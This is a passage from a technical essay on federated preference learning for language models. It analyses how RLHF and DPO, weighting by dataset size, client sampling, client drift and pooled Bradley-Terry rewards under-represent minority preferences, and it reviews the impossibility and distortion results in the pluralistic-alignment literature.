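Take one prompt with two answers, A and B, and suppose that the clients who prefer A hold a share $p$ of the total weight. If $d$ is A's reward minus B's, the reward model's loss on this pair is

$$L(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d)-p$, which is zero when $\sigma(d)=p$. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log-odds of A:

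$$d^{*}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 70/30 split, the reward gap is 0.85, and the reward model correctly predicts that A will win 70 per cent of comparisons. At this stage, anyone who inspected the reward model could still work out the size of the minority.

The trouble starts with the policy. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

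*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result for both RLHF and DPO. It gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. The figures below are illustrations calculated from the formula, for a reference model that gives both answers equal probability.

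| Minority's share of the weight | Reward gap | Minority's share of answers, β = 1 | Minority's share of answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.04 | 49% | 40% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 7.9% | 2.46 | 7.9% | 1 answer in 47 billion |

Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, accept that stopping early reduces the effect, but point out that the optimum is still distorted. They call the extreme case preference collapse, and cite earlier findings that language models often put more than 99 per cent of their probability on the dominant opinion.

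Even $\beta=1$ preserves the split only if the reference model is neutral. If the reference model already favours the majority's answer 90 per cent of the time, the odds of that answer after training are 9 × 70/30, or 21 to 1, and the 30 per cent minority gets 4.5 per cent of the answers. If it favoured the minority's answer equally strongly, the minority would get 79 per cent. Neutral reference models are rare in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and found that the model's relative probability for one answer in the pair was very often close to 0 or 1, possibly because the answers differed in length.

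Developers can undo some of this sharpening. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near the reference model. With the right setting, the policy reproduces a 70/30 split, again given a neutral reference, but in their experiments quality dropped before the policy became fully proportional. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty, and one of their two models began to produce text so improbable that it was meaningless. A version that applied the new penalty only to plausible answers brought the policies 29 to 41 per cent closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did. These changes make the policy more closely match the preference weights it receives, whatever those weights are.

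### Compromise answers

With three or more answers, the larger group's favourite does not always rank first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks answers by their Borda score, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer drawn at random.

Suppose 60 per cent of the town would rather read an answer recommending a full car ban, then one recommending a weekend ban, then one recommending no ban. The other 40 per cent put the weekend ban first, no ban second and the full ban last. The full ban wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each rival, for a score of 0.6. The weekend ban wins 40 per cent against the full ban and all of its comparisons against no ban, for a score of 0.7. The minority's favourite, the weekend ban, gets the highest reward because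 the majority ranks it second rather than last. Averaging under-represents a minority most when everyone else ranks its favourite answer last.

This protection disappears if developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems have done this. The full ban then wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. The FedBis server does something similar when it keeps only the selector's preferred answer from each pair.

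### Weighting by dataset size

So far $p$ has been a share of the weight, which in FedAvg is the share of preference pairs. Suppose seven clients who prefer A hold 1,000 pairs each and three who prefer B hold 200 each. The three are 30 per cent of the clients, but they hold 600 of the 7,600 pairs and so get 7.9 per cent of the weight.

Weighting clients by the amount of data they hold can also let a minority outweigh the majority. If six clients with 200 pairs each prefer A and four clients with 1,000 pairs each prefer B, the six hold 23 per cent of the weight, and the trained model will favour B.

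The mathematics of federated learning does not require weighting clients by dataset size. Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered Sampling*, note that the weights can be any set of numbers that add up to 1, and that weighting by dataset size is merely common. It remains the standard objective in recent work on language models, such as *FedSDR* (2026). Size weighting is reasonable when clients agree, because a client with more examples gives a more reliable estimate of what they all want. When clients disagree, it favors those that gave more feedback, and the amount of feedback may have little to do with how many people a client represents or how much the outcome matters to them. In the summarization data that Wu and colleagues used, size weighting would count the largest client 12,985 times as much as the smallest. Kim and colleagues drop size weights when sorting clients by preference,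 arguing that the weights would sort them by data volume instead.

Weighting every client equally would restore the three clients' combined weight to 30 per cent. At $\beta=1$, this would nearly quadruple their share of the answers. At $\beta=0.1$, their share would rise from one in 47 billion to about one in 4,800, and most users would still never see one of their preferred answers. Fairer weights therefore do little on their own if policy training sharpens them this much.

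### Clients who miss the round

A server normally trains with only a few clients at a time, so a small group is often missing altogether. Kim and colleagues' server draws 5 of 40 clients in each round. If 5 of the 40 belong to a minority, the chance that a round includes none of them is

$$\binom{35}{5}\Big/\binom{40}{5}\approx 0.49$$

A group of 15 would miss only 8 per cent of rounds.

Random draws are fair on average, since the minority still supplies an eighth of the participants over the whole run. But each round starts from the model that the last one produced, so the clients in the final rounds have the most influence on the final model. Fraboni and colleagues describe how the clients in a round improve the model for their own data while making it worse at capturing what is distinctive about the absent clients.

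Some servers draw clients in proportion to their data and then average the copies equally. Each client's expected weight equals its data share, but its weight in individual rounds is much less regular. With the ten clients above and five draws a round, the three minority clients would all be absent from 66 per cent of rounds, compared with 8 per cent if the server picked five different clients with equal chances. When one of them is drawn, it counts for a fifth of the average. Fraboni and colleagues' method draws each of the five places from a different mix of clients, which makes every client's participation steadier. It is designed to keep the expected weights unchanged, so the three clients would appear in more rounds but still have a combined expected weight of 7.9 per cent.

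Clients missing from training rounds are a more serious problem when they aren't missing at random. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that clients with slow connections or weak hardware may fail to return their updates in time, and that the model will come to represent the faster clients. Training for more rounds will not correct this. A rural clinic that misses every deadline has no weight in the average, however many preference pairs it holds.

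### Drift during local training

FedAvg matches training on the pooled data only if each client takes a single step per round. Clients usually take many (30 in Kim and colleagues' experiments) to reduce communication, and each step moves a client's copy of the model closer to the one that would suit that client alone. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues analysed this effect, called client drift, in *SCAFFOLD* (2019). The server's model moves towards the average of the clients' separate best models, which generally isn't the model with the lowest average loss. This happens even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly.

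A simple illustration has ten clients with equal amounts of data, of whom seven always choose A and three always choose B. The model consists of a single number, the reward gap. With one small step per round, the gap settles at 0.85 and the model predicts A 70 per cent of the time. Now let each client train until its own copy gives its favourite answer 99 per cent, which takes a gap of 4.6 in that direction. The average is

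$$0.7\times 4.6-0.3\times 4.6=1.84$$

and the model predicts A 86 per cent of the time. Drift has cut the minority's share from 30 per cent to 14 per cent before policy training even begins.

Drift can also work in a minority's favour, because it gives more weight to clients whose choices are consistent. Suppose the seven clients choose A 75 per cent of the time and the three choose B 99 per cent of the time. The pooled data favour A by 53 to 47. If every client trains its copy to completion, the average gap is −0.61, and the model favours B by 65 to 35. This example reduces each model to a single number, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Highly consistent clients may well be common in federated systems. According to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), each client sees only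 a fragment of the range of preferences, often a single kind such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

Training adapters instead of whole models does not avoid the problem, and *ILoRA* (2025) argues that the low rank of LoRA adapters makes the divergence worse. Several corrections exist. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client store an estimate $c_i$ of its own usual gradient, while the server keeps the average $c$ of these estimates. In every local step the client replaces its gradient $g_i$ with

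$$g_i-c_i+c$$

This correction subtracts the client's usual update direction and adds that of all clients combined, which keeps the local steps close to those of pooled training. FedProx, an earlier method, penalizes a client's copy for moving away from the global model. *SDFLoRA* (2026) notes that most of these corrections were designed for training whole models.

Correcting drift returns the model to the optimum of the weighted average loss. In the first illustration, this only restores the minority's share from 14 per cent to 30 per cent. A method can therefore remove drift completely, and show faster and more stable training, while the policy still does not reflect the preferences of three clients in ten.

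### Capture and cancellation

How averaging fails depends on whether the opposing groups are equal in size. If one is larger, the sign of the reward gap matches that group's preference, and policy training amplifies that preference. The global model then suits the larger group well. If the groups are equal, their preferences cancel, as the teacher's and the immunologist's did. The policy stays where the reference model was, so neither group gains anything on that question from taking part.

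Capture is harder to notice than cancellation because the usual scores look good under capture and poor under cancellation. On a question that divides clients 90 to 10, a captured model agrees with 90 per cent of all choices, while a cancelled one agrees with about half. A developer who saw only the average would prefer the captured model, even though it is wrong every time for one client in ten. Cancellation may be what a developer wants if the aim is distributional pluralism.

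Exact cancellation is also fragile. At $\beta=0.01$, the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues give, a 51 to 49 split produces a policy that picks the majority's answer 98 per cent of the time. The order in which clients take part can also upset the cancellation. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the global model's accuracy averaged about 50 per cent when the groups were equal in size. When they were unequal, its accuracy was 98 per cent for one large group and near 10 per cent for one small group. But those two groups differed on humour as well as reading level. Because the 40 clients were evenly divided on humour, group sizes cannot explain why the model favoured one side on it. The server's chance selection of clients is a likelier cause.

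### Measured losses

Experiments with real human judgments support parts of this account, although the clearest did not use federated training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. They built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings, each with a different way of handling disagreement among raters, and used DPO to fine-tune seven models on each set. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' responses.

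| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. This is good evidence against voting but much weaker evidence against averaging, which did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average of five-point ratings still reflects a strong objection that a majority vote would discard. The poor result for unanimous cases is partly due to a lack of data, because Ali and colleagues counted any difference in ratings as disagreement, even a 4 against a 5, and raters differed on about 85 per cent of the responses. The experiment measured toxicity, so it does not show directly whether minority raters got the answers they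 wanted.

The choice of raters made a modest difference to the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and those trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Agreement within each demographic group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In systems such as PluralLLM, each client is a whole group of people, so it has already averaged away much of the disagreement among its members before the server averages across clients.

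In a test closer to the federated setting, Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the most common answer to each survey question across all groups. Each model then ranked the answer options once per question, and they scored that ranking by how well it matched each group's own. For Gemma-2-2B, the average ranking score fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst-served group's score from 0.434 to 0.329. They attribute this to majority labels misrepresenting minority groups. But the average fell slightly more than the worst-served group's score, so the training seems to have made the model worse at ranking for everyone. When the task was to predict the distribution of opinion, training on majority labels raised average scores for two of the models by 0.10 to 0.12 but left inequality between groups about the same.

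### When averaging does no harm

Averaging does clients no harm beyond slower training if they would all label the same pair the same way, even if their prompts differ. It is also harmless when labels differ only through random error. Suppose everybody prefers A but each person misclicks 20 per cent of the time. The labels split 80/20, and at $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives A 99.9999 per cent of the time, which is what everybody wanted. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree 37 per cent of the time, probably in large part because of noise. Overweighting the majority corrects for such noise, which may be why their own fully proportional setting performed worse.

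Sometimes people have no strong preference, for instance between two synonyms. Always picking the slightly more popular word is unfair to nobody, but it makes the writing repetitive. When asked for short stories about a doctor, Slocum and colleagues' DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name.

It is uncertain how much disagreement is of the harmful kind. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *FGD-Align* that annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one public dataset, MultiPref, and 24 per cent in another, HelpSteer2. The causes included wordiness, formatting, vague instructions and refusals on safety grounds. Added context can settle disagreements caused by vague instructions, but disputes over refusals may be real conflicts of values. Pan and colleagues' method trains less decisively on contested pairs, and they score it on those pairs by how close its predictions come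 to 50 per cent. That score suits ambiguous cases, but in a real conflict of values it treats the cancelling of opposing preferences as success, and it favours a prediction of 50 per cent even when annotators split 70/30.

A developer cannot tell from the pooled totals whether clients disagree with one another or each client's own choices are split. Ten clients who each choose A 70 per cent of the time produce the same reward gap (0.85) and average loss (0.61) as seven who always choose A and three who always choose B. But in the first case every client's own loss is 0.61, while in the second it is 0.36 for the seven and 1.20 for the three. A client that labelled pairs at random would have a loss of 0.78. Clients can report these losses to the server without revealing any preference pairs.

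## What a single preference model cannot do, even with all the data

Even if every client shared its preference pairs, took part in every round and trained without drift, so that the server had exact data on how the whole population chooses, some clients would still get answers they don't want. How much of that is unavoidable depends on what "a single model" means, and the phrase has three meanings in the literature.

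### Three kinds of single model

A single reward function gives each answer one score, whoever asked for it, and a single policy gives everybody the same distribution of answers to the same prompt. A single set of weights can be much more flexible, because one network can take information about the client as an extra input and answer the teacher and the immunologist differently. For example, the selector in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* infers a short list of numbers from a client's past choices, and those numbers influence which of two answers the selector chooses. Even an ordinary chatbot has some of this flexibility, since users can describe themselves in the prompt.

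The known limits apply to different kinds of model:

| Limit | Applies to | Does not apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from groups that want different answers | Any policy that answers everyone alike | A policy that receives the group as an input |
| Gap between a pooled reward and a group's own | A reward function fitted to pooled choices, and the policy trained on it | A single policy trained in another way |
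| Borda rankings and failures of voting axioms | Rewards fitted by Bradley-Terry | Other ways of choosing one reward function |
| Missing information about strength of preference | Any method that uses anonymous comparisons | Methods that link each client's judgments |
| Unstable rankings from combined rewards | Any rule except a weighted sum | Scores that share a common zero |

A set of weights that receives enough information about the client can avoid all of these limits, although it still has to learn that client's preferences from some data.

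### The distance between two groups

Take a question with three possible answers. Group A would give them 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time, and group B 10, 10 and 80 per cent. Total variation distance measures how far apart two such distributions are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two groups it is ½(0.7 + 0 + 0.7), or 0.7.

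Now let $q$ be any single distribution of answers. Going from A to B by way of $q$ cannot be shorter than going directly, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,q)+\mathrm{TV}(q,B)\;\ge\;0.7$$

and at least one of the two distances is 0.35 or more. The even mixture (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) is exactly 0.35 from each group, so no policy can do better for the group it serves worse. If group A holds 90 per cent of the weight and the policy matches the weighted average, it is 0.07 from A and 0.63 from B.

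The argument holds for any training method, network size or amount of data. A policy given the group as an input could match both groups perfectly. But the bound concerns only how well a policy reproduces each group's distribution of answers, and a group might be content with an answer that its members seldom choose first.

### The impossibility result for pooled rewards

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a limit on ordinary RLHF with one reward function. Each group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the population and has its own Bradley-Terry preferences. Rewards are linear: every answer has a fixed list of features $\psi$, of length at most $D$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\phi$. With unlimited data, the pooled weights $\phi^*$ reproduce the average of the groups' preferences, and they must differ from group $u$'s own weights:

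$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how unusual group $u$ is. It is the total variation distance between $u$'s preferences and those of some other group $j$, minus the greatest distance between $j$ and any of the remaining groups. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. With more, the bound covers a group at the edge of the range of opinion but may be uninformative for one in the middle.

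The proof starts from the triangle inequality, which shows that the average preferences are at least $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ away from group $u$'s. Since small changes in the weights can change Bradley-Terry probabilities only slightly, the two sets of weights must also be some distance apart. Chakraborty and colleagues then carry this over to the policy. They define the alignment gap as the amount of group $u$'s own RLHF objective (reward minus the KL penalty) that it loses by using the pooled policy instead of the best policy for that group:

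$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

In this formula, $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L_\pi$ is a constant that is finite only if every answer keeps some minimum probability.

The last step of the proof omits a square. The line before it contains $\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|^2$, so the result should contain $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the group is 20 per cent of the population, that factor is 0.16 rather than 0.4, so the guaranteed gap is less than half as large.

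The qualitative conclusion survives, and there is a shorter route to it. From the exact solution of the RLHF problem, the gap works out at

$$\text{gap}_u=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{pooled}}\,\|\,\pi_u\big]$$

which is zero only when the pooled policy is already the best one for group $u$. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A with probability 0.8, and the other 30 per cent prefer B with probability 0.8. The pooled preference for A is 62 per cent. With $\beta$ at 1 and a neutral reference model, the minority's gap is 0.42 and the majority's is 0.09. Both groups lose something, and the minority loses almost five times as much.

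"Impossibility" is a strong word for Chakraborty and colleagues' result, because it concerns only a reward fitted to pooled choices. In their own small experiment, one policy satisfied two groups with different preferences. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, using preferences from a simulated majority of 80 per cent that wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20 per cent that wanted short ones. Neither group cared about the other's criterion. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, but a policy trained to help whichever group was worse off produced reviews that were both positive and short. A single reward function that added a bonus for brevity would presumably have worked too.

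Their larger experiment involved a real conflict. GPT-4 played users who wanted answers fit for a primary-school pupil and users who wanted answers that only a PhD student could follow. As the first group came to outnumber the second, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less and less well:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
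| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to push the model's accuracy on the minority's preferences below chance, and larger majorities did not improve its accuracy on the majority's. In the first row, the two groups' accuracies averaged 68.6 per cent. If the groups had judged the same pairs and disagreed about all of them, the average would have been 50 per cent, so on shared pairs they must have agreed at least 37 per cent of the time, even though they were defined by opposite instructions.

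### The compromise that a pooled reward makes

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with three or more answers, a single Bradley-Terry model generally cannot exactly fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry preferences. The pooled fit is therefore generally approximate, although Chakraborty and colleagues assume it is exact. This approximate fit orders answers by average win rate, which is called the Borda ranking.

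Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as an input. The identity of the client is one example. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model free to give any answer any score. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each answer's score is zero, which gives

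$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

The model's predicted wins for answer $a$ add up to its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so answers with more actual wins get higher scores.

A Borda ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, the American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give information about the grants a low score, even though the poorer students who depend on it lose far more than the others gain.

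The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value, under mild conditions, if people's variation around the average is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Pell Grant information doesn't meet this condition because opinions of it vary much more than opinions of, say, essay advice.

The pooled reward can fail even when the majority and the average favour the same answer. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For answer B, 90 per cent of people value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has by far the highest average value and beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 65 per cent, higher than A's 60 per cent, and the pooled reward ranks B first.

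The result also depends on which answers the developers choose to compare. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, after estimating a reward for each option from the responses of different political groups. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The other 80 per cent of rankings were stable. For half of the affected questions, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from uniform sampling was enough. Developers can partly fix this weakness. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that is robust to near-copies of an answer.

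### Failing a unanimous vote

Real reward models compute scores from features, so they cannot give every answer an arbitrary score, and this creates a further problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards over fixed features and assume that each voter's ranking also comes from a set of feature weights. They test two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks one answer above another, the learned reward does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a linear reward can match the majority on every pair, the learned reward does so.

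Bradley-Terry fitting fails both, even with a complete ranking from every voter. So does fitting with almost any other convex loss.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Answers A, B and C have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and C′ is almost identical to C, at (−0.01, 0.005). Seventy per cent of voters give the features weights of 1 and 3, so they rank the answers A, B, C′, C. The rest use weights of −1 and 0 and rank them C′, C, B, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives the features weights of about 0.44 and 0.20, which puts C′ about 0.003 below C. C and C′ are so alike that misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss, so the comparisons between A, B and C determine the weights.

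The fitting method is at fault, not the use of a single reward function. When scores are unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality, because it ranks answers by Borda score and a unanimously preferred answer has the higher one. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues construct a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that the features allow there and that respect every unanimous preference, then picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns a linear reward with fewer violations of the two axioms than Bradley-Terry, on both synthetic and real preferences.

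Neither axiom protects a minority. If 51 per cent of voters share one ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt all of it, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer. Satisfying both axioms is still worthwhile, because it means the model respects unanimous and majority preferences.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference data may not be enough to identify the answer with the highest average value, so a developer cannot always avoid the Borda ranking by choosing a better loss. Suppose half of the clients value answer B at 3, the other half value it at −1, and everyone values A at 0. B is better on average. If the values of B were 1 and −3 instead, A would be better. But if people always choose the answer they value more, both populations split 50 to 50, so no algorithm can tell them apart from their choices.

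People who choose according to the Bradley-Terry model reveal a little more, because they choose more consistently when they care more. Even so, Shirali and colleagues prove that under any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average reward. If we multiply the rewards of any population by 100 and add indifferent people until the original population is 1 per cent of the total, the average rewards stay the same, but 99 per cent of the comparisons become coin flips. With larger multiples and correspondingly more indifferent people, the data from any population look like random noise.

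Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how costly this can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is $\sigma\big(s(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $s$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. (They call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

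$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With $s$ at 5 this is about 2.5, so the best method may deliver only 40 per cent of the achievable utility.

In the worst case, 2.47 per cent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives the special answer 0 and the others 0.01. With $s$ at 5, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and every comparison splits 50 to 50. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the others.

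Pooled RLHF and DPO do worse than this minimum. When the policy may move any distance from the reference model, their distortion is at most the square of the figure above, and for large $s$ it is at least about twice the minimum. When the policy has to stay near the reference model, distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never gives. That answer then dominates the fit, which is inaccurate for the answers the policy can actually give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

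The analysis favours Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a reward function. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with those of any other permitted policy. Nash learning's distortion equals the minimum, with or without the limit on distance from the reference model. But this guarantee concerns average utility, and the method produces one policy for everyone.

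These are worst cases, and a single preference model may do much better on ordinary data. Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A standard reward model trained on anonymous labels still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs.

Federated learning has an advantage here because each client holds all of its own judgments together, whereas pooling preference pairs without names loses track of which judgments came from the same client. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of judgments from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary, and they use that estimate to correct the DPO loss. With enough comparisons, a client could fit its own reward function. FedAvg loses this advantage when it merges the clients' models into one.

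### Combining rewards learned separately

Suppose each group has its own accurate reward function and the server must combine them to train one policy. Comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to an added constant, so the combining rule should rank answers the same way whatever that constant is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum does this.

Maximizing the lowest group reward can favor a different answer after a constant is added to one group's scores, even though this changes none of that group's choices. Suppose group A scores two answers at 0 and 3, and group B scores them at 2 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the second wins. If we add 5 to both of group A's scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the first answer wins. The average favors the second answer both times. This is a serious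 objection to max-min training on raw Bradley-Terry rewards. It does not apply when scores mean the same thing for every group, such as how closely an answer matches a group's survey responses.

Averaging rewards can protect a small group with strong preferences. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people score two answers at 0.5 and 1, while the other 10 per cent find the second answer offensive and score it at −10. The second answer wins 56 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it higher, but the first has the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that averaging can also be dangerous if the group with the most extreme preferences wants something harmful. Shirali and colleagues regard how to weight people's rewards as a social and policy question, and allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

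Learning the average directly requires a lot of data. If every group labels every pair, a version of DPO finds the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. It works because, when groups choose independently according to the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they unanimously pick A rather than B depend on the sum of their reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that finds the right policy must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. If ten groups were each evenly split, only one pair in 512 would be unanimous. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding these pairs, but requires more training and storage.

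### Averages within a group

When a client is itself a group, giving every client its own model leaves the same problem within that client. If half of a country's people belong to group A from the earlier example and half to group B, the country's overall distribution is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). A model personalized to that country could match this distribution exactly and receive a perfect score, while remaining 0.35 from each group's distribution.

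American opinion shows the same pattern. One Pew question in Shirali and colleagues' study asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The fourth option, "not at all likely", was the first choice of Republicans but the second choice of people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda ranking put the third option first, although every political group ranked it second or third. If the United States took part as one client, a fair score across countries would not show these differences.

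Smaller groups reduce the averaging but leave less data for each model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias from mixed preferences and variance from small samples. The best group size therefore depends on both how much data there is and how much people disagree.

Even a single person may apply different standards at different times. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some comparisons record which answer a rater found more helpful, and others which one was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4 per cent, and the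 one trained on both 25 per cent. One person who judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness could produce the same mix of comparisons.

### The case for a common model

A single preference model can have high average accuracy while failing the same clients on every contested question, because people share many preferences. In the two human-annotated datasets that Pan and colleagues used, annotators agreed on most pairs. Ge and colleagues' example shows that pooled fitting can get even a unanimous preference wrong. A shared model is still a good starting point. Clients who agree benefit from pooling because each one's data make the shared estimate more reliable, and a common model is the only choice when the system cannot tell who is asking.

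Some rules should hold for everyone. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual tastes, and few people would want a model to explain how to make a weapon because one client preferred it. Such a rule limits what any client can get but leaves open the choice among permitted answers. The server could enforce it and still give the teacher and the immunologist different explanations of vaccines. Someone also has to decide which rules apply to everyone, and a majority could use that power to impose its own tastes.

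The HH-RLHF results suggest that pooling safety judgments with ordinary preferences is a weak way to enforce safety rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues did better with a single model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the harmful answer ranked higher 13 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the ordinary pooled model, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The low end drops when an answer is very bad by some people's standards, so a single model can take some account of disagreement.

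A common model can also be used to find answers that most groups accept. In the example of groups A and B, suppose the middle answer is everybody's close second choice, like the weekend ban on cars. Both groups might then be happier with a policy that always gives that answer than with one that gives them their least favourite answer almost half the time, even though the first policy is far from each group in total variation (0.9). If a town can adopt only one traffic policy, an acceptable compromise may be what people need from the model.

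Compromise is less attractive when each person could have what they want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally sized groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their preferences ranks medium summaries first, although these have the lowest average reward of the three lengths. These readers don't have to share a summary, and a model that was given each reader's preference could satisfy all of them.

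## Weighting the groups' scores on the server

If all clients must share one policy, someone has to choose how it compromises between their preferences. The server can make that choice by changing the weight of each client's loss or score, without needing any preference pairs. Reweighting predates preference training, and earlier versions show how far it can help clients who disagree.

### Training for the worst-served client

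FedAvg weights clients by the size of their datasets, which amounts to assuming that people will use the finished model in the same proportions as they supplied examples. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, called this assumption risky, partly because a phone may contribute data only when it is charging or online. Their alternative prepares for every possible set of weights:

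$$\min_w\;\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

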